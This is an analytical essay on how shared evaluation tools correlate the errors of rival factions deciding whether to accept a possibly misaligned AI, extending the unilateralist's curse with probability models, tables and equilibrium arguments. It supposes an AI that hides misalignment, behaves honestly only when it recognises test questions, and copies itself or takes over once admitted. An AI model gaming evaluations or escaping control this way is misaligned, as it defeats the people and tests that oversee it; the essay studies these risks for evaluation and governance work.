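# Correlated errors when rival factions share AI evaluation tools

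## The unilateralist's curse and what factions share when they judge an AI

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects them all, and each acts on its own judgment. A harmful step becomes more likely as the number of agents grows, because the most optimistic agent determines whether it is taken. The name comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of its examples, nineteen of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations decide against spraying sulphates into the air to cool the planet, but the twentieth sprays them because it thinks the benefits exceed the costs. The same problem arises with advanced AI when several groups could each deploy a powerful system and none knows for certain that it is safe. The original model treats the agents'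 mistakes as independent, but groups that judge an AI by the same tests, the same research methods or the same developer's assurances may well make the same mistake.

Suppose an AI system offers five rival factions (two states, two companies and a political movement) help with research, planning and the defence of computer networks. A faction here is any group able to act on its own judgment of an AI. Some people in every faction suspect that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users or makers did not intend, and that it may be hiding this. To help, the AI needs access to computers, money and staff, which any faction can grant without asking the others. The help is worth having if the AI is trustworthy, but if it is misaligned, a single faction's acceptance gives it a foothold, and the damage will spread beyond that faction.

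### Five independent judgments

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, an action has a true value V*, positive or negative, that includes its effects on everyone. No agent can observe V*. Each forms an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each agent draws its error independently from the same distribution. In the worked case, no agent is selfish, and the distribution centres on zero, so no agent is biased towards optimism.

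Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an agent goes wrong if its error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, if d exceeds −V*. It holds back, correctly, with probability F(−V*). For all N agents to hold back, each must do so, and with independent errors the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one agent acts is whatever remains:

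P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that accepting the AI's help has a true value of −1, and that the factions' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Accepting is then a bad idea, but a competent faction could still mistake it for a good one because its true value is only one typical error below zero. F(1) is 0.841, so each faction errs with probability 15.9%. All five hold back with probability 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.422, so at least one accepts with probability 57.8%. With ten factions this probability rises to 82%, and with twenty, as in the sulphate example, to 97%. A worse idea is easier to recognise, but having more factions still raises the risk. At a true value of −2, a single faction errs about 2% of the time, and at least one of five errs about 11% of the time.

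The group is much less likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting a trustworthy AI. If accepting the AI has a true value of +1, each faction wrongly declines with probability 15.9%. But because one faction's acceptance commits all five, the group misses the benefit only if every faction declines, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

The curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues note that it is also a sort of reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates approaches the true value, while the highest estimate rises further above it. With five factions and a true value of −1, the average estimate should be near −1, but the highest will on average be about +0.16, which is enough for acceptance.

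Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to restrain unilateral action. A later reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, stresses that the curse depends on agents acting naively on their own estimates. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects ordinary institutions to weaken the curse in most of life, but not for technologies that are new, loosely regulated and carry a small chance of disaster, such as future AI.

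The figure of 57.8% depends on independence in one step, raising 0.841 to the fifth power, which is valid only if one faction's error gives no information about another's. If all five factions instead read the same report, believe it equally and so make exactly the same error, they all hold back with probability 0.841. The chance that anyone accepts is then 15.9%, the same as for one faction alone. But whenever one faction is wrong, all of them are, so none is left to warn the others.

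Real cases lie somewhere between these two, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledged in an earlier version of their work on the model, the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). In a note to their calculation of how cautious each agent should be, they wrote that actual agents are likely to have "different priors and non-independent information". They added that the model could include this "at the price of a far more complex model", but they did not build that model in the paper.

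### What rivalry changes

Besides independence, the original model assumes that an agent acts if and only if it believes the step is good on the whole, and that the step's value does not depend on who takes it. The five factions strain these assumptions too, because the faction that accepts gets the AI's help for itself, and each would rather have that help than watch an opponent have it. Bostrom and colleagues set such cases aside in another note of the working paper, where they point out that a self-interested agent can go wrong in two ways: it may overestimate its own gain, or it may be right about its gain while everyone else loses.

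Private gains make acceptance more likely. Suppose each faction counts the common harm in full but also gains 0.5 privately from being the one that accepts. The true value is still −1, but a faction now accepts if its error is above 0.5. Each accepts with probability 31%, and at least one of the five accepts with probability 84%. With a private gain of 1, these probabilities rise to 50% and 97%. Beyond 1, a faction would accept even if it knew the true value exactly, so better testing could not stop it. The problem is then a conflict of interest and has little to do with the unilateralist's curse.

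Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out an extreme version. Two rivals race to deploy an AI that matches people at all mental work. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is aligned, and both suffer ruin if it is not. Ruin is equally likely and equally bad whether a rival leads or follows, so its size does not affect which role the rival prefers. With invented values of 50 for the prize, 1 for the deployment cost and 100 for each side's loss from ruin, and an even chance that the AI is aligned, the leader expects −26 and the follower −50, so both prefer to lead even though the leader expects a loss.

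The cancellation holds only if each side assumes the other will deploy. −26 is a poor result compared with nobody deploying, and among the five factions it is often unclear whether anyone will accept. Tan also describes a "saviour premium", an extra incentive to go first that comes from believing one's own safety work is better than the rival's. Tan treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, which I think stretches the term.

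 The original curse comes from random error and would afflict factions that thought perfectly well of one another.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* objects that once agents pursue different goods, nothing guarantees that the step happens more often than it should. That seems right for many political quarrels. But the five factions still share one question of fact, which is whether the AI is misaligned. The answer is the same for all five, and a faction that hopes to profit from a trustworthy AI can expect little from a misaligned one. Evaluation tools can correct a faction's belief about the AI, but they don't change what the faction privately stands to gain.

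### Tests, interpretability methods and assurances

An evaluation tool is whatever a faction uses to judge an AI, and factions can share three kinds. The most familiar is the behavioural test, which gives the AI tasks or questions and scores what it does. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, runs an honesty test called MASK in a monitoring project that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. If a Chinese faction and an American one both relied on MASK, an AI that recognised its questions and was honest only while answering them would mislead both.

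Interpretability methods let people judge an AI by its internal computations as well as its outputs. A language model's working state is a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A sparse autoencoder, one prominent interpretability method, re-describes that list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each entry stands for. Alibaba's Qwen Team released dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 entries for its own models, with at most 50 or 100 entries active at a time (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). When one model switched to Chinese while answering in English, the team found that an entry for Chinese text was strongly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. Similar dictionaries already existed for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*,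 2026).

These companies share only a method for building dictionaries, since each layer of each model needs its own. Two factions could apply the method separately to the same AI and make different mistakes, but they would still share the method's blind spots. If a dangerous tendency left no stable trace in the AI's activations, neither dictionary would be likely to contain an entry for it.

A developer assurance is a statement by an AI's maker about its safety, which others accept without repeating the work. One example is Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Every reader has to presume the same thing, so if it is false, they are all wrong about it. An assessor can at least list the developer's claims separately from its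 own findings, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The entry there for self-reported results shows that the developer reported none for hacking ability.

### Common error, private error and common-mode failure

With shared tools, the single error d of the original model splits in two. A faction's estimate becomes V* + c + e, where c is the common error, which is the same for all five factions, and e is the private error, which is specific to each. A badly designed question in a test that everyone uses contributes to c, as does a fact that a developer leaves out of its report. One faction's own mistakes contribute to e, such as its engineers setting the test up wrongly or its leaders reading a middling score as a good one. The original model has only e, and the case of the single report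 that everyone believes equally has only c.

Tools often return a verdict instead of a number. A wrong verdict is either a false pass, which labels a dangerous AI trustworthy, or a false alarm, which labels a trustworthy AI dangerous. When each faction acts on its own verdict, a single false pass can let a misaligned AI in. A private false alarm does the group little harm, because another faction will probably accept the AI, though the faction that raised the alarm may lose a lot by turning down help that a rival now has. But a false alarm from a shared tool can make all five factions reject a good AI at once.

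Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten safeguards fail in the same circumstances, it is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard. Dung and Mai also survey seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively conclude that many of the ways these techniques can fail overlap. This is a theoretical judgment that isn't based on measured failure rates, and the survey doesn't cover safety evaluations.

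Ten safeguards in a row protect people unless all of them fail, so a shared cause of failure makes things much worse. Five factions acting separately, by contrast, are safe only if none of them fails, so perfectly shared error lowers the chance that at least one wrongly accepts the AI, from 57.8% to 15.9%. But one flaw in a shared tool can still give all five factions a false pass, leading all of them to accept the AI.

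### Why rivals share at all

Rivals often share evaluation tools, partly because building their own takes so much work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has offered Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for free since May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, dropped its own system after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". Other governments have adopted Inspect too. Across the main geopolitical divide, a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lists Inspect among its references, which shows that the laboratory knows of the tool but not that it relies on it. Companies have a different reason to want common tests. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns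 that if every government develops a competing standard, companies will face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations.

Expertise is also scarce, and the same people work with several sides. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of a Chinese model, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so a third government that consulted both would have received one judgment instead of two independent ones.

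Outsiders can study the internals of a private model only on the developer's terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the same assessor access to their most capable internal models and substantial unpublished information. Each company could redact material that concerned it, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. METR says it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) say the companies' external reviewers are not truly "independent". A faction that commissions its own assessment of a private model may therefore receive the developer's own assurance in another form.

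Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, give up most of this control, because any faction with enough computing power can then run whatever tests it likes. But CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still well behind the strongest closed American models. Factions still have to ask the developers of those closed models when they want to test them.

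## What a shared error does to the curse: the mathematical models

Independent errors and one identical error are the two ends of a scale. The cases in between can be modeled by keeping the standard deviation of each faction's total error at 1 and varying ρ (rho), the share of that error's variance that comes from the common error. The private error supplies the remaining 1 − ρ. Raising ρ makes the factions' mistakes more likely to coincide but doesn't change how accurately each faction judges. For example, if accepting the AI has a true value of −1, each faction wrongly accepts it 15.9% of the time at every value of ρ.

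Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, split the errors of AI judges in the same way. For the five factions the calculation has two steps. First, hold the common error fixed. Write it as √ρ·w, where w is a single draw from a standard normal distribution that all five factions share. A faction then accepts if its private error exceeds 1 − √ρ·w, which happens with probability

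q(w) = Φ((√ρ·w − 1) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. With w fixed, only the private errors still vary. These are independent, so the probabilities multiply as they did in the original model: all five hold back with probability (1 − q)^5, and all five accept with probability q^5. The second step averages both results over every possible w.

When ρ = 0.5 and the common error w is zero, each faction accepts with probability 7.9%, and at least one of the five accepts with probability 34%. If the shared evidence makes the AI look better than it is by one standard deviation (w = 1), those figures rise to 34% and 87%. At w = 2 they are 72% and nearly 100%, and all five accept with probability 19%. Averaged over w, at least one faction accepts 41% of the time and all five accept 1.5% of the time. With independent errors, those averages are 57.8%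 and 0.01%, and with one identical error, both are 15.9%.

The average number of factions that wrongly accept is 0.79 in all three cases (five times 15.9%), but shared errors concentrate these mistakes in fewer occasions. When at least one faction wrongly accepts, the average number doing so is 1.4 with independent errors, 1.9 at ρ = 0.5, and five when the error is entirely common.

For a trustworthy AI worth +1, the chance that all five factions decline it rises from 0.01% when their errors are independent to 1.5% when they are partly shared and 15.9% when they are fully shared. A shared tool therefore reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong refusals. If the two kinds of AI are equally common and the two mistakes equally bad, sharing is better overall, since the group's error rate falls from 29% to 16%.

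### How harm grows with the number of mistakes

A simpler model makes it easier to see what is at stake. Suppose each faction's test gives a misaligned AI a false pass 10% of the time. With probability s all five factions receive one and the same verdict, and otherwise each receives its own. Then

P(at least one false pass) = s × 0.10 + (1 − s) × (1 − 0.9^5)

P(five false passes) = s × 0.10 + (1 − s) × 0.1^5

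The expected number of false passes is 0.5 for every value of s, so if each acceptance added the same amount of damage, sharing would not change the expected harm. The effect of sharing therefore depends on how many acceptances it takes to do the damage. The table shows the probability that enough factions accept.

| Acceptances needed | Separate verdicts (s = 0) | Half the time shared (s = 0.5) | One verdict (s = 1) |
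|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Two | 8.1% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Three | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

If the AI needs only one acceptance, sharing cuts the risk to a quarter. If it needs two, sharing raises the risk slightly, and if it needs all five, sharing raises it drastically. The result for two depends on the quality of the tests. When the false-pass rate is above about 13%, one shared verdict is safer than five separate ones in that case too.

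If the first acceptance does damage D and each later one adds d, expected harm is 0.5·d + P·(D − d), where P is the chance of at least one false pass. Sharing lowers P, so it lowers expected harm exactly when D is greater than d.

Which case fits a misaligned AI depends on facts about the AI that no model of voting can settle. If the AI can copy itself elsewhere once a single faction admits it, safety depends on every faction refusing. Bostrom and colleagues observe that anyone can spoil an arrangement that needs everyone, such as a treaty that all signatories must ratify. But factions that rejected the AI would still have their computers and staff, and would still be suspicious of it, so they might expose it or cut it off. Suppose the AI does damage of 1 if it gets into one to four factions, and damage of L if it gets into all five and nobody is left to resist. Separate tests give an expected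 loss of about 0.41, and a single shared test gives 0.1 × L. Sharing is therefore worse once L exceeds about 4.1, meaning that an unopposed takeover is more than about four times as bad as a contained one.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general version. They study a coordinator that acts on beliefs about its teammates when several of those beliefs tend to be wrong together. Shared errors help if an extra mistake does less harm once others have already happened, and hurt if it does more. In their smallest example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If either mistake is enough to lose a task, fully shared errors cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%. If the task fails only when both beliefs are wrong, they raise it from 4% to 20%.

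Beaumaster and Schrater also tested the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on one another's hints. In most versions, teams lost points when players shared misreadings, as predicted, because one player could no longer make up for another. In a version where a single blunder could end the game, the harm and benefit of sharing cancelled out, although they had predicted a net benefit. The AI case also mixes errors that others can make up for with errors that are ruinous on their own, so one should be wary of confident claims about whether sharing helps or hurts overall.

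Bank regulators have already faced this problem. A bank lowers its own risk of failure by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in similar ways, several may fail at once. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes how, if avoiding multiple failures is given extra weight, the holdings each bank would choose conflict with those that best protect the system.

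### How bad a shared test could be

Suppose the first acceptance of a misaligned AI does nearly all the damage. If five factions run separate tests, each with a 10% false-pass rate, at least one faction accepts the AI 41% of the time. A single shared test could therefore have a false-pass rate of up to 41%, about four times that of each separate test, without making a wrong acceptance more likely. A test that unreliable would be of little use, and it matches the separate tests only because they give the AI five chances to pass. It would also put the AI into all five factions 41% of the time.

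The same arithmetic appears in a debate about hiring. Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", where every firm screens applicants with the same software, worry that it shuts some people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They grant that an applicant would have better odds under varied algorithms if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, but object that this assumes extra jobs. The number of factions that may accept an AI is not fixed, so the case they set aside for hiring applies here, with a misaligned AI as the applicant that benefits from being able to apply again. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm may make a fault easier to find and remove, because outcomes trace back to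 one ranking. This is also an advantage of shared evaluation tools, provided someone looks for faults.

### How cautious each faction should be

So far, each faction has naively accepted whenever its own estimate was above zero. A more careful faction would set a higher threshold. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true value V* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each agent's error has the same standard deviation. A lone agent should halve its estimate because its error varies as much as the true value, but half of a positive number is still positive, so its threshold is zero. For two agents with independent errors, the best common threshold is 0.54, and for four it is about 1. The same calculation for five gives about 1.13.

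The margin is needed because a faction's acceptance makes a difference only if every other faction has declined, which means that all their estimates fell below the threshold. A faction at the threshold should combine this unfavorable evidence with its own. The best threshold is the estimate at which a faction that does this expects the AI's value to be zero. More factions mean more unfavorable evidence, so the threshold rises.

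With a threshold of 1.13, the chance that at least one of five factions accepts an AI worth −1 drops from 57.8% to 8%. But all five also reject an AI worth +1 about 5% of the time, which almost never happened with naive factions.

If all five factions read the same report and take the same number from it, each already knows the others' estimates from its own. Each is then in the position of a lone agent, and the threshold returns to zero. The threshold falls slowly at first as the shared part of the error grows. For two factions, it is 0.54 with independent errors, 0.39 when half the variance is common, and still 0.18 when nine tenths is. The zero threshold also assumes that the factions start out neutral about the AI. Factions that start out pessimistic should require a positive margin even from a shared report.

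A faction therefore can't set its threshold without knowing how much of its evidence the others share. If all five read one report but each sets its threshold at 1.13, as if their errors were independent, they accept the bad AI less than 2% of the time and reject the good one 55% of the time. If they have independent evidence but think they are sharing, the chance that at least one accepts the bad AI returns to 57.8%. When a wrong acceptance could be catastrophic, the first mistake is clearly preferable.

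### Taking the decision out of each faction's hands

These examples all assume separate use, where each faction acts on its own method's verdict. In pooled use, the factions instead combine their verdicts into one decision that binds them all. Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, including a majority vote and a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest agent decides. The next table shows the chance that the group accepts an AI worth −1 under different rules.

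| Rule | Independent errors | Half the variance common | One common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any faction may accept | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| One named faction decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority of five | 3.1% | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 1.5% | 15.9% |

Common error helps in the first row and hurts in the last three. Factions that share a tool but act separately get about the same protection as if one of them decided for everyone. Factions that pool their decisions gain most from independent errors, and sharing a tool removes that gain. In the last column, the choice of rule no longer matters. Li and Hai prove this for any committee of fixed size, showing that every voting threshold gives the result of a single agent as the correlation approaches 1.

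Adding voters doesn't eliminate a majority's error either when the voters share errors, because Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors. When half the variance is common, Li and Hai's formula gives a minimum error, 7.9% in the worked case, however many factions vote. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect voting in their own proposal to reduce bias only if the individual biases are at least partly independent.

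Rivals may refuse to bind themselves to a vote. For agents that can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each imagine a vote and go ahead only if it judges that most of the others would approve. This restrains an optimist who knows that its view is unusual, but it won't restrain a faction that has the same favourable report as everyone else, because that faction will correctly predict a majority in favour.

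### Equilibrium: reasoning from being the only one to act

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses game theory to reach a similar caution, adapting an analysis of jury voting by the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer. In the version that fits the factions, the AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or misaligned, each of n factions gets a pass or fail result that is correct with probability p, and all of them want the same outcome. The post examines whether "accept if you got a pass" can be an equilibrium, meaning that no faction would gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

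Suppose the other factions follow that rule. One faction's choice then matters only if none of the others accepts, so it should reason as though none of them does. But if none accepts, every one of them got a fail. Setting its own pass against n − 1 fails, the faction should believe that the AI is trustworthy with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five factions and tests that are right 90% of the time, this probability is 1 in 730. The faction should ignore its pass and decline, so the naive rule is not an equilibrium.

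Declining every time is not an equilibrium either. If all factions decline whatever their verdicts, the others' refusals are not evidence about the AI, so a faction with a pass can again be 90% confident and accept. In the symmetric equilibrium, a faction declines after a fail and, after a pass, accepts with a probability that leaves every faction in its position indifferent between accepting and declining. For five factions with 90% tests, that probability is almost exactly one half. If the AI is misaligned, at least one of them then accepts it 23% of the time, compared with 41% for naive factions. If it is trustworthy, all five decline it 5% of the time. As the number of factions grows, the chance of a wrong acceptance levels off at 24%. According to the post, other values of p, or other costs for the two mistakes, can put that limit close to zero or close to one.

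Shared error undermines the inference from "nobody else accepts" to "everybody else got a fail". If all five factions always receive the same verdict, a faction with a pass knows that the other four also have a pass. If they act on it, the faction's own choice makes no difference. If they decline out of caution, the faction learns nothing about the AI from their restraint. Either way, there is no hidden bad news to allow for, so accepting on a pass becomes an equilibrium. The group is then wrong 10% of the time about each kind of AI.

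Factions that share most of their evidence still have good reason to hesitate. When they receive a single verdict half the time and can't tell when, a faction with a pass should accept with probability 57%, hardly more than with separate tests. If they share a verdict nine times in ten, this rises only to 70%. The others' silence is uninformative when the verdict is shared but strong evidence against accepting when it isn't, and even a small chance of separate verdicts has a large effect on how often a faction should accept.

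Such an equilibrium always exists for identical agents who can't communicate. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proves that if they adopt the best strategy they can all follow, none of them can improve on it alone. The proof assigns a probability to each complete set of observations and doesn't require the observations to be independent, so it also holds for shared tests. But it requires identical preferences, which rivals don't have. Armstrong also shows that where the strategy involves randomising, one agent can change its probabilities without making the outcome worse. Even the smallest private gain from having the AI is then enough to make an indifferent faction favour accepting it.

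Armstrong thinks it plausible that agents could do even better by taking different roles. The example of five factions with separate 90% tests supports this. If they let one named faction decide, they err 10% of the time with either kind of AI, compared with an average of about 14% in the randomising equilibrium.

### Do people reason like this?

People mostly don't correct for the curse, or don't correct enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Each person could impose an event on everyone, and those with this power shared a goal but had different information. Participants often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, and as a rule they acted too often. A dislike of being solely responsible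 for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, which is roughly the factions' position. But a shared test might weaken that restraint by giving each faction something to blame.

Eyster and Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* offers an explanation for this sort of behaviour, which is that people predict well enough how often others will act but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know. The resulting winner's curse appears reliably in laboratory auctions. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes one experiment in which even construction managers with real bidding experience did no better than students, although the curse usually weakens as people gain experience of the game itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites contrary evidence from a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found impressively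 rational bidding by firms in US federal auctions. Those firms could learn from one auction to the next, whereas factions deciding whether to trust a new kind of AI may get very few rounds of practice.

### The first faction to decide

In the models so far, every faction decides once, at the same moment. In practice, factions gather evidence over months, and one decides before the rest. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models observers who each collect evidence for and against a hypothesis and decide as soon as the balance reaches a fixed level of confidence in either direction. At each step, they all see the same observation with some probability, and otherwise each sees its own. They never learn what the others have seen or decided.

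If the evidence is all private or all common, the first observer to decide is exactly as accurate as one working alone. If it is a mix, the first decider is less accurate than a lone observer but just as confident, and its accuracy is lowest when about half the observations are common. For two observers the loss of accuracy is small. If each decides at odds of about 7 to 1, a lone observer is right 88% of the time, and the first of a pair with half its evidence in common is right 86%. The loss grows with the size of the group. In simulations with a hundred observers, accuracy rose almost steadily from the first decider to the last, and early deciders could be up to 20% less accurate than late ones.

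The cause is a selection effect. When the common evidence is misleading, each observer's private evidence tends to point the right way, which delays the observer's decision. The first to decide is the observer whose private evidence least contradicts the common evidence. When the common evidence is sound, private evidence supports the same conclusion and everyone finishes at about the same time. So an observer who finishes well ahead of the others has probably relied too heavily on the common evidence.

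This complicates the earlier result that more sharing steadily lowers the chance of a wrong acceptance. That result counted five chances to go wrong, one for each faction, and sharing reduced their effective number. When the first verdict settles the matter, whether it is to accept or refuse, there is only one chance to go wrong, and partial sharing makes an error more likely. Races to adopt an AI share features of both cases, since other factions can still accept after an early refusal, but an early acceptance may settle the matter.

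Waiting for a few more opinions helps surprisingly little. When Stickler and colleagues let the first fifth of the group settle the question by majority, the result was only slightly more accurate than the first decision and could still be worse than a lone observer's. Knowing that one is first is more useful. An observer who can see that nobody else has decided should infer that the others hold contrary evidence and lower its confidence, which is the equilibrium argument applied to the timing of decisions. The finding assumes that observers have equal ability and equal standards. If one faction has better evidence than the others, it will tend to decide early and to be right.

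### Whether the curse needs lifting

Some critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it matters much. In a 2016 response, Armstrong expected ordinary institutions to weaken the curse, and he points out that many of them make good use of overconfident individuals. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later stages of drug development are designed to catch such problems. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are worthless.

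Both examples rely on somebody further along who can correct the optimist. That protection was already in doubt for AI, and shared error weakens it further because a second reviewer who runs the same test as the first will pass the same bad AI. Armstrong also notes that extreme and rare risks leave little data, so judgments rest on models, different actors reach very different views, and the curse gets worse. If the factions borrow one another's models, their views converge and the curse weakens, but they all adopt the models' errors.

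*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* goes further and objects to lifting the curse at all. It cites historical figures who defied what most of those around them thought right, including Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and argues that people already face enough pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues had raised the same difficulty and offered two replies. The first is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. The second is that even if unilateral action has done more good than harm overall, this may be because past societies were far too deferential and the curse happened to counteract that. Neither reply disproves the historical claim, but the second limits what follows from it, since a bias that was useful against the Church in the seventeenth century may be of no use in a race between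 well-funded rivals.

The post also argues that where a dangerous technology needs special care, as weapons do, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. That seems too quick. Lewis and colleagues cite the team that synthesised horsepox and published its genome. Other researchers might have held back for fear of helping to make a biological weapon, but once the team had published, their restraint could no longer keep the information private. With a possibly misaligned AI, people disagree about whether there is a harm to understand at all. One commenter on the post argues that unilateral action may have been good until now but may stop being good once a technology can do irreversible damage. Others reply that people in every age have thought their own time was special in this way.

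Another comment on the same post describes a population in which 90% take their opinion on some question from one guru, and the other 10% follow many different teachers who all agree that the guru is wrong. The dissenters hold more independent opinions than the 90%, who share one, but a naive reading of the curse would count any action the guru favours as broadly supported and treat the dissenters as reckless unilateralists. The commenter advises thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally. Five factions that have all read the same favourable test report are in the position of the guru's followers, and under a principle of conformity that only counted heads, the one faction with a different test would have to go along with them.

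## What agreement between factions is worth, and how people misjudge it

Suppose a sixth government has not tested the AI and knows only that all five factions report a pass. How much this should reassure it depends on whether the passes came from independent tests or shared tools. Assume the AI had a 30% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and that the factions' tests pass trustworthy AIs 90% of the time and dangerous ones 30% of the time.

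The odds of danger start at 3 to 7. A dangerous AI is a third as likely to pass as a trustworthy one, so each independent pass divides the odds by three. One pass brings them to 1 to 7, which is a 12.5% chance of danger, and five independent passes bring them to 1 to 567, or 0.18%. But if all five factions report the result of the same test, there has been only one pass, and the chance of danger is still 12.5%. A government that treats the five reports as independent passes underestimates the danger by a factor of about 71.

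Usually the government won't know which case it is in. The next table shows how the danger depends on the prior probability that all five verdicts come from a single test.

| Chance that the five verdicts are one verdict | Chance of danger after five passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 0.39% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 12.5% |

Even a 1% chance that five factions share one test more than doubles the risk that they all pass a dangerous AI. Such an AI gets through five separate tests only 0.24% of the time but gets through one shared test 30% of the time, so the 1% chance of sharing accounts for more than half of all unanimous false passes.

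Mixed results from separate tests can therefore be more reassuring than unanimous passes from a shared test. A dangerous AI is seven times as likely to fail a test as a trustworthy one, so a fail multiplies the odds of danger by seven. Even so, four passes and one fail from separate tests leave a 3.6% chance that the AI is dangerous, compared with 12.5% after five passes from a shared test.

### Condorcet's theorem and its independence condition

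The classic argument for trusting agreement is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a jury of five and 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

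Votes can be "independent" in the theorem's sense and still tend to agree, because competent jurors are each likely to be right. The theorem requires that once you know the truth, learning one juror's vote gives you no further information about another's. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how demanding this is. If you know that a defendant is guilty and hear that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty", Condorcet's condition implies that you should not change your prediction of the eleventh vote. In a real trial, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too.

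The condition fails because jurors all judge the crime from the same evidence, which is presented in court. Dietrich and List therefore model two steps, in which the truth produces the evidence and the evidence produces the votes. In their model, a competent juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority almost certainly reaches the ideal reading. The probability that the majority is right then approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it beyond that.

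This applies to factions that all read one test report. Suppose each faction reads the report correctly 80% of the time. After one favourable reading, the chance that the AI is dangerous is 18%. It falls to 14% after two and to 12.5% after five, where it stays. The factions' agreement is worth something because it makes it unlikely that they have all misread the report, but it can't correct errors in the report itself. Dietrich and List make the same point about guilt "beyond any reasonable doubt". Even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction if the evidence doesn't support enough confidence to convict. Likewise, a government that will accept the AI only if the chance of danger is below 5% can't reach that threshold by asking more factions to read the same report.

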